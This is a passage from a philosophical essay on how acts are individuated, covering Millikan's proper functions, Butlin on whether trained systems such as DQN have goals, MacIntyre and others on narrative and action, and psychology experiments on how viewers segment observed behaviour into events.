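Millikan argues that recording only the body's movements, and leaving their effects to physics, does not avoid the choice, because the movements raise the same problem. When Amos blinks, his eyelids cover his eyes, his lashes come free of his eyebrows, and the lashes point briefly at his navel or his toes. Recurrence does not settle which of these counts as behaviour, because the lashes come free in every blink. Obeying a law does not settle it either. The knee jerk obeys a very reliable law, but students of behaviour are interested in it only as a clue to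 the mechanisms inside.

Her own criterion is the behaviour's history. A behaviour's *proper function* is the effect that helps explain why the mechanism behind it has kept being reproduced. Amos's movement counts as running away from the cat because the systems that move him helped his ancestors survive by getting them away from predators, not by getting them closer to brooms or large cities. Learning can also supply functions. If people smile when a man blinks, and he comes to blink more as a result, producing smiles becomes a purpose of his blinking, even if he never thinks of it. By the same reasoning, the trained rat is pressing a bar for food, not casting a shadow. Since functions depend on how an animal normally relates to its surroundings, she concludes that psychology cannot study only what happens inside the animal.

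A critic can accept that descriptions of behaviour refer to the environment but deny that they are therefore descriptions of function. "Amos moved two metres away from the cat" mentions the cat, but anyone with a tape measure can check it without knowing what purpose running serves for mice. "Amos moved towards London" is equally neutral about function. Biologists can also recognise a behaviour by its form. Allen and Bekoff point out in *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior* that anatomists identify an organ by its shape and then ask what it does. Similarly, an observer can learn to recognise a dog's play bow by its posture before finding out whether it tells other dogs that what follows is play.

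This reply succeeds against the claim that every description assumes a function, but it is weaker against Millikan's point about selecting a description. Someone who records the bow has already ignored the angle between the dog's tail and magnetic north, and must have had some reason for doing so. That reason need not be function, since the observer may have chosen the posture because it is easy to see or because it predicts what the dog will do next. Millikan could call such a choice an unspoken guess at function, but it would then be hard to say what could count against her view. She has good reason to say that the movement alone does not determine which description to use, but it is less clear that only history can determine this.

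If history does decide, a film of Amos is far from enough. Allen and Bekoff say that a claim about function requires evidence that the trait had the claimed effect in ancestral populations and that this effect made those ancestors fitter. Biologists usually infer both from living animals, assuming that conditions have not changed much. But experiments on present behaviour can mislead. A frog flicks its tongue at small pellets that cross its field of view, but nobody concludes that the tongue's function is to catch pellets, because frogs did not evolve among them.

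Even a complete selection history might not single out one effect. The flick of the frog's tongue catches a fly, which feeds the frog, which lets it live to breed, and selection favoured the whole chain. As Okasha observes, calling one link "the" function is partly a convention about how to divide the chain. Selection history excludes the shadow and London, but the observer must still decide how far along the chain of useful effects the description should go.

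### Whether goal statements in biology are literally true

Something can have a function without having a goal. A stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. Even when a behaviour has both, they can differ. Larry Wright's example is plankton that rise and sink over the course of the day. Wright thought the goal of this movement was to keep the light around them constant and its function was to keep up their oxygen supply. Okasha thinks the function is more likely to be avoiding predators. Either way, someone who experimented with lamps would discover the response to light but not why it evolved.

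Okasha asks whether statements such as "the goal of the bird's dance is to attract mates" are literally true, and his answer depends on how biologists use them. Some biologists apply "goal" to any process that reliably reaches an end, such as a tadpole growing into a frog or a wound healing. He suspects that these processes may have little in common except that they remind people of someone aiming at something. Humans tend to see purposes from an early age, even where there are none. He would accept that the processes share a real property if they all turned out to involve an inner representation of the end, but he does not claim that they do.

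He is more confident about some animal minds. Scrub jays delay hiding food when other birds are watching, and plovers feign a broken wing, adjusting the act closely to where the predator is. Researchers have explained both behaviours by what the birds want. Yet a *Portia* spider takes long detours to its prey by following a simple rule about the horizontal lines it can see, although it appears to plan the route.

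Experiments can sometimes tell such cases apart. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two tests for a rat that presses a lever for food. In the first, the experimenter makes the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing is only a habit. In the second, the experimenter makes the food depend on a different action and sees whether the rat can learn the change. Okasha finds the second test too strict, because an animal might act on something like a desire without being able to learn what causes what. He also doubts that any list of behavioural tests could remove the need for judgement, and allows that Dennett may be right that there is no sharp line between real and apparent goals.

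Biologists use goals in a third way when they say that swallows migrate because they want to escape the cold. Okasha takes this as a metaphor about natural selection, but a useful one as long as the animal's traits all serve its own reproduction. Some traits serve a parasite instead. When a parasite called the liver fluke infects an ant, the ant climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where it is likely to be eaten by a sheep, the fluke's next host. An observer who followed the ant all day would see it gather food for itself and then climb for the benefit of its parasite, and no goal of the ant's own would explain both.

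### What training gives a machine

Training, like natural selection, keeps what has the right effects, so trained machines might acquire functions in a similar way. Patrick Butlin argues in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2022) that they do acquire functions this way, but that only some kinds of training also produce goals.

Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's theory of agency. On this theory, a bird that eats red pellets is acting if it learned to eat them in response to an inner state that correlates with red pellets, and learned this partly because of that correlation. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets the same conditions. Training on labelled pictures adjusted it to make the correct label more probable, and inner patterns that correlated with pandas came to produce the answer "panda". These patterns have a function, but it seems wrong to call AlexNet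 an agent with a goal.

He contrasts it with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Nobody told DQN the correct move. It estimated a value Q(s, a), the total future reward it could expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and corrected each estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where *R* is the reward it has just received, *γ* is a factor that discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the next state. If the next state is promising, the estimate for the action that led there goes up, even if that action earned no points. Over many games, credit passes back from a reward to the moves that prepared the way for it.

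This lets DQN learn to make some moves because they lead to situations where more reward is available, which Butlin calls instrumental value. He holds that a system has goals, and is an agent, only if its behaviour comes from a learning process of this kind. AlexNet could not learn this way because its labels had no influence on which picture came next. A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best isn't generally an agent either, even though it receives rewards, because its choices do not change the situation it faces next. Butlin also excludes language models that have learned only to predict the next word of existing text, but models with further training by reinforcement could meet his conditions if their outputs affected what came next.

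On this account, a system's complete policy can fail to show whether it has goals. Suppose engineers train a second system to copy DQN's moves, treating them as the correct answers, as AlexNet was trained on labels. A perfect copy would make the same move as DQN in every situation. Butlin holds that DQN would have goals and the copy would not, because only DQN's learning was sensitive to the consequences of its moves. He similarly accepts that a replica of a living person, formed by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent, although it would behave exactly like one.

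Many people will find this hard to accept, because the copy would win as often as DQN, recover from the same setbacks, and get the same results on Nagel's tests. Butlin replies that DQN is hard to distinguish from AlexNet if we consider only what happens at the moment of choice, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. He also concedes that instrumental value helps to explain the copy's moves, because it explains why DQN first made them. The remaining disagreement is about whether a goal can pass from one system to another by imitation. More games would not settle this, since both systems would play the same way.

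## Does picking out an act require telling a story about it?

Millikan holds that a behaviour's history determines what it is for. The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave history an even larger role. In chapter 15 of *After Virtue* (1981), he argued that nobody can say what a person is doing without placing the behaviour in a history, and that these histories have the form of stories. If he is right, no rule could pick out acts in a physical record without also picking out the stories they belong to.

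### MacIntyre's gardener

MacIntyre's example is a man at work in his garden. Someone asks what he is doing, and the true answers include digging, gardening, taking exercise, preparing for winter and pleasing his wife. The argument runs as follows:

1. Several descriptions are true of the same movement.
2. Which of them tells us what the man is doing depends on his intentions, and on which of his intentions serve others.
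3. Nobody can understand an intention apart from the setting in which someone has it, such as a household or a marriage.
4. Every setting has a history, and the histories of the people in it are part of that history.
5. So to say what the man is doing is to place his movement in a history.

Anscombe would accept the point about descriptions and most of the point about intentions. MacIntyre adds that we can find out which intention matters most by asking what the man would do if his beliefs changed. Porter's examples are that he might not think exercise did him any good, or might think his wife didn't care. If he would stop on learning that she didn't care, he was digging to please her, but if he would carry on because frost is coming, he was preparing for winter. As preparation for winter, the half hour of digging is part of a yearly round of household work, and as a way of pleasing his wife,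 it is part of the history of a marriage.

MacIntyre concludes that "an action is a moment in a possible or actual history" (from pages reproduced in the blogger JAGL's *Enacted Narratives, Intelligibility and Narrative Embedding*). He adds that the notions of a history and an action are equally fundamental, and that each requires the other.

The test of changed beliefs requires knowing the man's policy, or at least the part that covers cold weather and an indifferent wife, but it does not require telling a story about his act. Extra runs would distinguish the corridor robot's three programs in the same way.

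The claim about settings is convincing for gardening, paying a bill or moving a chess piece, but less so for running away from a dog. Even where a setting matters, its present state may be enough. In chess, a player may castle only if neither the king nor the rook has moved, so a photograph of the board does not show whether the move is legal. But a note that neither piece has moved would supply the missing information without the whole history of the game.

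The word "possible" also makes MacIntyre's conclusion too broad, since any movement is a moment in some possible history. Even a spasm could open a story about an illness. MacIntyre relies on a further idea, that an act must be intelligible. In his example, a young man at a bus stop turns to a stranger and tells him the Latin name of the common wild duck. We understand the sentence, but not what the young man is doing. He may have mistaken the stranger for someone who asked him about ducks in the library yesterday, his therapist may have told him to talk to strangers, or he may be a spy giving a password. Each of these short histories would make the remark intelligible, but a recording of it would be the same in all three cases.

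This is a better example than the gardener, because the onlooker can't make sense of what he sees until he learns the history. But only one of the histories need be true, and whether it is true depends on what happened in the library or at the therapist's.

### Context and narrator

The claim that an act depends on its *context* is easy to confuse with the claim that it depends on a *narrator*. Context is everything relevant beyond the movement, such as the agent's state of mind, the rules of a game, or earlier and later events. A narrator is someone who selects and arranges the facts. To separate the two claims, we can imagine keeping the whole history of the world the same and changing only the person who describes it. The act depends on a narrator if the act itself would be different, but not if the new narrator would only give a different true description of it.

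MacIntyre accepts the first conclusion and rejects the second. He writes that "stories are lived before they are told", except in fiction. The gardener is preparing for winter even if nobody ever mentions it. He also thinks we are at most co-authors of our own stories, because other people and circumstances constrain what we can do.

The gardener may well be a narrator himself, since he has some idea of what he is doing and that idea helps to make it gardening. But his idea is part of the context, and a complete record would include the state of his brain. His having that idea doesn't let later narrators decide what he was doing.

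Van Dijk's *Philosophy of Action and Theory of Narrative* defines an action as an ordered pair, (Int(*x*), *y*), in which a person intends to do *x*, the body does *y*, and *x* = *y* if the action succeeds. Davidson's climber shows that this is too simple, since an intention and a movement can match by accident. Still, the definition makes an act depend on intention as well as visible movement, and it mentions no story or narrator. Van Dijk also notes that many descriptions of action, such as a psychologist's report on behaviour, are not normally called narratives.

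### Events that come later

Arthur Danto, who gave basic acts their name, argued in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) that historians depend on *narrative sentences*, which refer to at least two events at different times and describe the earlier one. His best-known example is "The Thirty Years War began in 1618." Danto imagines an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens, including what people think, and writes it down immediately. The chronicle is more than a physical record, because it describes thoughts as thoughts. Yet its entries for 1618 would not include the sentence about the Thirty Years War, because nobody yet knew how long the war would last.

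According to Porter, Danto's work shows that later events can change what an earlier act was. A more cautious reading is that they make new descriptions of it true, as a death on Friday makes Monday's shooting a killing. On either reading, the chronicle lacks a later event. If it continued to 1648, it would include the end of the war, and it would then be true, regardless of who was writing, that a thirty-year war had begun in 1618. Narrative sentences can also describe events that are not acts, such as "The first tremor of the eruption came on Tuesday."

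Danto also discusses the claim that a man "is planting roses". This can be true while he is still digging the hole, even if he dies before a single rose is in the ground. In that case, a longer record would still show no roses being planted, so the description must depend on what the man intends, which is again a fact about context.

Danto does say that nobody can write history without a criterion of relevance. A historian writing about the start of the Thirty Years' War in 1618 must choose which of countless later events to mention. That choice affects what the book contains, but the war happened independently of what anyone later wrote about it.

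### Acts as verdicts

H. L. A. Hart, a philosopher of law, came much closer to making acts depend on a narrator. In *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights*, from the late 1940s, he argued that saying "he did it" primarily ascribes responsibility rather than describing what happened, much as a judge's ruling gives somebody a right to a piece of land.

Hart took the law of contract as his model. A contract needs an offer and an acceptance, but even these can fail to make one if, for example, there was fraud or a threat, or one of the parties was insane. Hart called such concepts *defeasible*, because a further fact can defeat a claim that seemed well established. He thought that the concept of an action was defeasible too, and that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions could replace the exceptions. If he was right that calling something an act is a kind of verdict, then even a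 complete record would contain no acts until somebody gave a verdict. Porter welcomes this conclusion and identifies Hart's ascription with his own idea of editorial selection.

Peter Geach replied to Hart in *Ascriptivism* (1960). Someone can say "If the guard switched off the lamp, the camera recorded nothing" without holding the guard responsible for anything. If we then learn that the guard did switch off the lamp, we can conclude that the camera recorded nothing, but only if "the guard switched off the lamp" means the same on its own as it does after "if". Since it ascribes no responsibility after "if", ascribing responsibility cannot be what it means. Geach joked that by Hart's method one could claim that calling a man happy does not describe him but "macarizes" him (pronounces him happy).

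Philosophers who hold similar views about moral language have worked on answers to Geach ever since, so his argument may not refute every theory of this type. But Hart himself left this essay out of his 1968 collection, saying that its main claims no longer seemed defensible.

Claims about what someone did are defeasible even if we reject the theory of verdicts. If we learn that someone pushed the guard's arm against the switch, we withdraw the claim that the guard switched off the lamp. But the push is an event, so a full record would contain it. Hart's exceptions instead cast doubt on whether anyone could write a complete rule, because whoever wrote it would have to foresee every kind of exception.

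### Complex systems

Alicia Juarrero's argument for narrative draws on the sciences. In *Dynamics in Action* (1999), she treats the brain as a complex system in which an intention works as a constraint, making some paths more likely than others. The path the system takes depends on its past and its surroundings, and tiny differences can have large effects. She concludes that general laws cannot explain a particular action, and that explaining it requires telling the history of events that led to it.

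A standard formula shows how sensitive even a very simple system can be:

xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

Here *x* is a number between 0 and 1, and each value determines the next. A small difference between two starting values roughly doubles at each step on average, so two sequences that start one part in ten billion apart are largely unrelated after about 33 steps. If a brain behaves similarly, nobody could measure it precisely enough to avoid this problem.

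However, sensitivity limits prediction, and an observer who already has the trajectory does not need to predict it. The need for a history does not distinguish acts from other events either, since a meteorologist also explains a storm, which is not an act, by retracing how it developed. Juarrero gives a good reason to think that explanations of behaviour must include the past, but only as context.

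Porter makes the opposite complaint, that Juarrero brings in narrative too late. He says that researchers cannot know which brain processes belong to an intention unless they already have a story about what the person intended. He seems right about how research would have to proceed, but needing a story to identify those processes does not mean that the story makes them an intention, just as a doctor's diagnosis does not give the patient the disease.

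### Porter's "distributed ontology"

In *Living in Spin*, Porter argues that an act gets its being from its *narratability*, which means that a story about it must be possible, though nobody has to tell it. Events become narratable when something that could have gone otherwise affects someone's interests. Porter also argues that acts have a *distributed ontology*, meaning that changing something far away from an act can change what the act is. He contrasts this with the way scientists treat a system, which they try to isolate from the rest of the world.

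Porter goes beyond this claim about context and says that the standards of relevance come from us. He considers the objection that an act is just a set of trajectories, so every act is already on the list of all possible sets. For the nine moments of the corridor log, that list has only 2⁹ = 512 entries, counting the empty set. He answers that an act leaves out most of the physical detail in such a set and includes the meaning by which somebody sorted the trajectories in the first place. The objection certainly provides no method for picking out acts, because nobody can tell from a list of 512 sets which of them are acts. But the meaning could come from the agent's intentions and setting, as MacIntyre thinks, in which case later narrators would have to discover it.

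To show that narrators have real choices, Porter uses a 1977 essay in which MacIntyre discusses Hamlet. Hamlet could see events at court as a Norse tale of revenge, a test of a Renaissance courtier or a struggle for power. Until he settles on one, he does not know what to treat as evidence, and without evidence he cannot settle on one. The predicament is real, but it concerns what Hamlet can know and what he should do. It does not change the fact that, within the play, Claudius poisoned the old king.

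Porter does not accept every narrative. He says that a true narrative gives a correct and fair account of everyone's interests, the goals people intended and the consequences so far, and that a community judges whether it succeeds. It is unclear whether the community can be wrong. If it can, something other than its judgement determines what the act was. If it cannot, "correct" seems to mean only that the community agrees.

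### Are stories imposed on events?

The philosopher of history Louis Mink rejected the idea that lives have the form of stories. In a 1970 essay that MacIntyre quotes, he wrote that "stories are not lived but told". According to Mink, life has no beginnings, middles or ends, and battles are decisive or hopes unfulfilled only in stories. But he allows that life contains hopes, plans and battles. On his view, people act first and events gain a plot only when somebody tells them, whereas Porter puts the story before the act.

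MacIntyre argues that lives have endings because people die. He admits that people can argue about when something ended. The Roman republic may have ended with Caesar's murder, at the battle of Philippi or when Augustus took power, or it may have ended gradually. He thinks that all these answers imply that it really ended. They do imply this, but they don't give an observer an exact boundary. Mink could accept that the republic was gone by a certain date and still say that someone has to choose the event that ends the story.

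Hayden White, a historian and literary theorist, denied more specifically that any sequence of real events is in itself tragic or comic. He held that historians supply the type of plot. In his example, Michelet told the French Revolution as a romance and Tocqueville told it as an ironic tragedy. MacIntyre disagrees, and his example is Thomas Becket, the archbishop murdered in 1170. Medieval writers told Becket's life as that of a saint and an Icelandic saga made him a saga hero, but the modern historian David Knowles called it a tragedy, and MacIntyre thinks Knowles was right. Even if White is right about plots, the killers still killed Becket, and White did not claim that historians could make up such events.

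White also drew attention to a medieval chronicle, the *Annals of Saint Gall*, a list of years in which many are left blank and the rest have only a few words beside them. The entries mention a hard winter, a flood and a battle that Charles fought against the Saracens. They describe acts without connecting them into a story, which counts against the psychologist Jerome Bruner's claim, reported in *Outside the Box*, that people can describe lived time only in the form of narrative.

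MacIntyre answers such examples by quoting some disjointed travel notes by Samuel Johnson about soldiers, women and bad roads. He says that descriptions of acts without a narrative always turn out to be fragments of a possible one. Perhaps they do, but something that could be part of a story does not necessarily need the story to be what it is. The robot is in contact with the socket during its three moments there, whether they are part of a charging trip or a patrol.

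Galen Strawson's *Against Narrativity* (2004) rejects the psychological claim that people normally experience their lives as a story, and the ethical claim that they ought to. Some people, including Strawson, have little sense that the self they are now was there in the past or will be there in the future, and he thinks they can live perfectly good lives. This counts against MacIntyre's view that a good life has the unity of a single narrative, but not against his account of the gardener. Strawson says that if making coffee involves narrative merely because one must think ahead and do things in the right order, then the claim that we live by narratives is trivial.

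### Could a rule do the editing?

The arguments so far give good reasons to think that acts depend on context, but much weaker reasons to think that they depend on a narrator. A narrator edits by doing five things: choosing where an act starts, choosing where it ends, selecting which effects to include, joining interrupted parts, and supplying what would otherwise have happened. If all five could be done by a rule stated in advance, we would not need a narrator for each case.

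The corridor log opens with the robot in cell 2. A rule for where the trip starts, such as "begin where the robot last stood still", needs an earlier record and could still give the wrong start. If the robot had stopped on the way to let somebody pass, the rule would begin the trip after that stop. It would be better to begin the trip when the robot's program first selects the socket as its destination. This works for program A, which sends the robot out only if the battery is low. Program B sends it on the same trip whatever happens, so the trip might have to start when somebody switched the robot on.

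**Choosing the end.** A rule that ends the episode when the robot reaches its destination would end it at moment 4, before the robot has charged. Ending it when the condition that started the trip no longer holds works better for program A, because the episode then continues until the battery is no longer low. But program C sets out only if the lamp is off, so the same rule would end its trip at moment 3, when the lamp comes on and the robot has not yet reached the socket. Danto's narrative sentences add another difficulty, because they describe an event in terms of later ones. If the battery fails for good the next day, this was the robot's last charge. A rule could exclude that failure by ignoring everything that happens more than an hour after the movement, but it would also exclude the deaths in the poisoning case.

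Keeping only the robot's largest effects would not pick out its act, because its motors may well release more energy as heat than it takes to trip the lamp's switch. Under Millikan's rule, we would keep the effects that explain why people continued to build robots with this routine.

Someone might instead list the relevant kinds of effect in advance, but the biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that this is impossible for living things. *The Primordial Role of Stories* reports his view that evolution keeps producing new functions and new ways of making a living, that nobody can state all the possibilities beforehand, and that we need stories to tell what happened. If he is right, any fixed list will eventually be incomplete. A general test, such as "keep whatever helped the organism to reproduce", does not need a list, although someone must still choose the test.

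A report of an act can join separate stretches of movement. For example, someone who says that the robot lit the corridor for a while has joined its two crossings of the floor plate and skipped the charging in between. The log contains 45 candidate acts (9 × 10 ÷ 2) if acts must be unbroken, but 511 if they can have gaps, one for every non-empty set of its nine moments. A rule that joins two parts whenever the second would not have happened without the first joins too much, because the robot could not have come back over the plate without going out over it, and the same is true of nearly everything else on the trip. A rule that joins parts under the same intention, or the same instruction in a program, is more selective, but to use it an observer must be able to recognise intentions or instructions in the record.

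Some descriptions of an act depend on what would otherwise have happened. "The robot saved itself from running flat" is true only if it would otherwise have run flat. The log cannot show this, because it contains only what did happen. With a good model of the corridor, a rule could replace the robot's behaviour with something else, calculate the result and compare it with the log. If the robot had stayed in cell 2, for example, the lamp would have stayed off and the battery would have gained no charge. But the result depends on which alternative the rule uses. If the robot makes this trip every day and the rule compares it with an ordinary day, the trip made no difference.

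Always comparing with a system that does nothing would work for the robot, but not for Frankfurt's coasting driver. He does nothing to the controls, so by this rule he would have had no effect.

In each of these operations, a rule does better when it can use the program, the surroundings or other possible runs, as we should expect if acts depend on context. This also suggests that a narrator might still be needed where the context doesn't favour one description over another. With programs A and C, the condition that starts the trip gives an observer some reason to say that the robot went for the battery or for the lamp. Nothing in program B favours either answer. Its designer may have had a purpose, which would be further context. But if somebody copied the routine from another machine without caring what it did, there may be no fact to find, and a person who says that the robot went to charge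 itself is choosing that description rather than discovering it.

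## Where do people and algorithms place the boundaries between acts?

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have found that people watching the same film agree on where to divide it much more than they would by chance. This suggests that narrative editing is not a free choice. Viewers might agree because the movement has natural boundaries, or because they have all learned to expect the same things. Neuroscientists have since written programs that divide an animal's movement without a viewer.

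### Pressing a button when something ends

In 1973 the psychologist Darren Newtson asked people to watch films of behaviour and press a button whenever one meaningful unit ended and another began. Psychologists still use this method. Viewers may press at any moment, but they largely choose the same moments as each other, and choose them again when they see the film a second time (Hard, Recchia and Tversky, *The Shape of Action*, 2011).

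Boundaries also seem to carry more information than other moments. In 1976 Newtson and Engquist found that people were better at recognising and ordering still frames from the boundaries than frames from the middle of a unit. In 2004 Schwan and Garsoffky found that viewers remembered less of a film if the moments cut from it were boundaries.

Viewers can also change the size of the units on request. Zacks, Tversky and Iyer (2001) had people divide films of everyday activities twice, once into the largest units that seemed natural and meaningful and once into the smallest. The coarse units of making a bed include putting on the bottom sheet, putting on the top sheet and changing the pillowcases. The fine units of putting on the bottom sheet are spreading it, tucking in the corners and smoothing it out. Coarse boundaries tended to fall close to fine ones, as we would expect if people see large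 acts as made up of small ones.

Some closeness would occur by chance, so researchers compare it with random placement. If a viewer's fine boundaries fall at times f₁, f₂, …, fₙ, a mark placed at random before fₙ lies at an average distance of

D = [f₁²/2 + Σ(fᵢ₊₁ − fᵢ)²/4] / fₙ

from the nearest of them. With fine boundaries every eight seconds, *D* is about two seconds. Viewers' coarse boundaries usually lie closer than *D*. This need not mean that viewers think of one act as part of another, since both sets of marks could be responses to the same large movements.

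In 2007, Zacks and colleagues proposed event segmentation theory to explain these boundaries. A viewer keeps a working model of what is happening now, built from what she sees and what she knows about such activities, and uses it to predict the next few moments. Once someone has soaped a sponge and picked up a dirty plate, she can easily predict that he will wash it. When the plate is clean, he might take another, start on the cutlery or leave the kitchen. Her predictions begin to fail, she replaces her model, and she experiences a boundary. In later experiments, people predicted what came next less well across boundaries than within units, which supports part of this account. Brain recordings also suggest that pressing the button does not create the boundaries, because several regions respond at both coarse and fine boundaries even when people are simply watching.

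On this theory, a boundary depends on the viewer as well as the film. Someone who knows that the corridor robot always spends three moments at the socket will expect it to leave, and may notice no boundary when it does. A newcomer may be surprised when it leaves, and so notice one. Viewers would agree on boundaries to the extent that they see the same movement and have similar knowledge.

### Looking times and physical change

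Hard and colleagues tested whether people treat boundaries differently from other moments when nobody has asked them to look for any. They made slideshows from films of people cleaning a dorm room, eating breakfast, putting on make-up and assembling a television cart, using one still per second. Forty Stanford students each went through one slideshow at their own speed, trying to remember the actions. They then watched the film itself and marked its fine, intermediate and coarse boundaries, which came every 7, 16 and 42 seconds on average.

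The students looked longer at slides they later marked as boundaries. They looked longest at coarse boundaries, for about 1.03 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for the average slide. Those who looked longest at coarse boundaries also remembered more actions, although they did not spend more time on the slideshow as a whole.

To measure physical change, the researchers reduced each slide to outlines, so that lighting would not matter, and compared the brightness of matching pixels in neighbouring slides. Change was also greatest at boundaries, and greater at coarse boundaries than at fine ones. Hard and colleagues suggest that a program might recover at least the rough outline of an activity from these changes. But physical change accounted for only 11 per cent of the variation in how likely students were to mark an individual slide as a boundary, so a program that relied on it would probably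 mark many boundaries that viewers do not. Looking times also began to rise about three seconds before a boundary, while physical change began to rise only about one second before. This may be because people tend to look at the next object before they reach for it, and viewers notice the glance even though it barely alters the pixels.

In a second experiment, the researchers chose 60 slides from each film. Half were slides that students had often marked as boundaries, and half were those they had been least likely to mark. Forty new students saw all four sets, either in order or scrambled. All 20 who saw them in order looked longer at the boundary slides, and so did 16 of the 20 who saw them scrambled. Even in scrambled order, boundary slides differed more from the slide before them than the other slides did. So single frames from boundaries are distinctive in themselves, perhaps because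 they show a body finishing with one object and turning to the next.

Looking times reflected the hierarchy much less when the slides were scrambled. Fifteen of the 20 students who saw the slides in order looked longest at coarse boundaries, then at intermediate ones, then at fine ones, but only four of the 20 in the scrambled group did. A frame can apparently show that something is changing without showing how large an act has just ended. The comparison used the most and least popular slides, so the effect would probably be smaller for typical moments.

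### Whether goals add anything to movement

A change of goal usually brings a change of movement, so it is hard to tell which one a viewer is responding to. For example, someone who has filled the coffee maker must move a hand to switch it on. Su and Swallow (2024), in *People can reliably detect action changes and goal changes during naturalistic perception*, tried to separate the two statistically. They used films of a woman organising a desk and bookcase and a man washing laundry, shot simultaneously by a camera on the actor's forehead and another on a tripod. All 135 viewers, students at Cornell, marked where one event ended and another began, without being given a definition of an event. About half also marked changes of action, and the rest also marked changes of goal.

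Viewers pressed about 18 times a minute when marking actions, 4 when marking goals and between 5 and 6 when marking events. In every task their presses clustered more than they would by chance. Changing the camera view altered almost everything in the image but had little effect on agreement between viewers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a viewer's agreement averaged 0.59 with others who had seen the same view and 0.57 with those who had seen the other one.

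The researchers also recorded, for every second, how much the image changed and whether the actor touched or let go of an object. These features explained about 4 per cent of the variation in when viewers marked events. Adding the changes of action and goal that viewers had reported raised this to 15 per cent. Viewers were therefore using something beyond the recorded features, but it may not have been the goal itself, because a person who reports a change of goal may be responding to an unrecorded movement, such as a turn of the head.

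Levine, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues (2017), in *A Goal Bias in Action*, chose a film of the figure skater Michelle Kwan's short programme at the 1998 Olympics, which contains acts most viewers would not know. They asked ten skating coaches to name each sequence and find the frames where it began and ended, rewinding as much as they liked. All ten named the same six sequences. The frames they chose for the start of a sequence were spread over 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 1.9 seconds for the end.

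Another 25 skaters and coaches and 46 novices, half of whom had already seen the film once, watched it once through and pressed a key at each boundary they saw. On average, viewers marked 4.9 of the six endings but only 3.0 of the six beginnings. The experts' boundaries matched the earlier coaches' better than the novices' did, and having seen the film before made no difference to the novices.

Levine and colleagues call the preference for endings a goal bias, because they treat the end of a sequence as the skater's goal. To test whether it depended on particular movements, such as the landing of a jump, they showed the film backwards to 24 more novices, so that each jump began with the landing and ended with the take-off. These novices still marked more endings than beginnings, as those who saw the film forwards had done. If they had been responding to the look of a landing, they would have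 marked more beginnings. Most had not realised that the film was running backwards.

This result counts against the idea that viewers simply recognise certain postures, but it is weak evidence that they were detecting goals. Kwan never tried to land backwards on the spot where she had taken off, so viewers of the reversed footage were agreeing on the endings of acts she had not performed. Levine and colleagues suggest that novices respond to the cohesion of a movement, which a jump or a spin has whether the footage runs forwards or backwards. Viewers may just press when a connected burst of movement is over. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they told viewers to press when one unit ends and a different one begins.

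In *Intentionality Effects on Event Boundaries*, Mathis and Papafragou (2020) separated goals from movement more cleanly by showing only the result of an act. Their 43 students read a sentence about someone's goal and then saw a photograph of the outcome. For example, the sentence said that Jesse wanted to eat an orange with her breakfast, or that she wanted to use it as a garnish. In both cases the students saw the same photograph of a partly peeled orange and were asked whether she had peeled it. Another version of the sentence said only that Jesse wanted to peel the orange.

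Across 18 such items, the odds of a "yes" were about 2.4 times as high when the stated goal required only a little progress, as with the garnish, as when the sentence mentioned no further purpose. A goal that required more progress, such as eating the orange, made no difference, presumably because people already assume that peeling an orange means peeling all of it. The physical state was the same in each case, so the goal must have changed whether people judged the act complete. But they were answering a question about a still picture, so their answers may be better evidence of how people use the verb "peel" than of where they would put a boundary in a film.

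### Triangles that chase each other

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel used a short animation of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving in and around a rectangle with a door. Unlike film of a person, it gave viewers no face, gaze or familiar objects. Of 34 students who wrote down what happened, all but one described the shapes as living beings. Many saw the large triangle as a bully chasing the other two.

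People can evidently see acts in the movement of simple shapes, but Heider and Simmel did not ask where one act ended and the next began. In *Segmenting Ambiguous Events*, Martin and Tversky (2003) made two 84-second animations of three shapes, one based on Heider and Simmel's chase and the other on hide-and-seek. They asked 51 students to divide the animations into coarse and fine units, and half of the students described each unit as they marked it. Every student saw one animation forwards and the other backwards.

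After a single viewing, the 46 students included in the analysis marked about 21 fine units and 8 coarse ones. Coarse boundaries were 1.1 seconds from the nearest fine boundary, compared with 1.7 seconds for random placement, and it made no difference whether the film ran forwards or backwards. Only 39 per cent of the clauses in the descriptions implied an intention, as "chase" and "hide" do. Most described moving, turning and changing direction. The apparent conflict with Heider and Simmel's result may arise because people who have to say something every few seconds describe movements they would leave out of a summary of the whole film.

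Martin and Tversky then had 32 other students watch each animation five times before dividing it. This time, 69 per cent of the clauses implied an intention. These students marked fewer boundaries than the earlier group, about 15 fine and 6 coarse, but tended to put them in the same places. The second-by-second correlation between the two groups' boundaries ranged from 0.39 to 0.63, depending on the film, its direction and the size of the units.

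So people could divide the film in roughly the same way whether they saw shapes moving or characters chasing each other. Viewers seem to place the boundaries largely by changes in movement, and to work out the purposes largely from what they learn later. But the correlations are far from perfect, and the second group marked about a quarter fewer fine boundaries. Knowing the story may have led them to ignore some changes of direction because they were part of one chase.

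The results also pose a problem for the prediction-error account, because the students still marked boundaries after five viewings, when they should have known what was coming. A defender of the account could reply that the students knew the plot but could not predict exactly when each turn would come.

### When the movement is the goal

Dancing is a difficult case for any method that looks for what a movement achieves. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, showed 128 adults online an animated character who jumped, slid left and came back, jumped, slid right and came back, then jumped and slid left again. For 26 of them, the scene contained coloured balls and boxes, and the character seemed to fetch each ball and drop it into the box of the same colour. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space.

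When asked what Tim intended, all 26 people who saw the balls said that he was sorting them. Of the 102 who saw him in the empty space, 50 said that he meant to make the movements themselves, such as jumping and sliding in a pattern. Another 33 suggested a purpose that wasn't shown, such as looking for something or trying to reach it.

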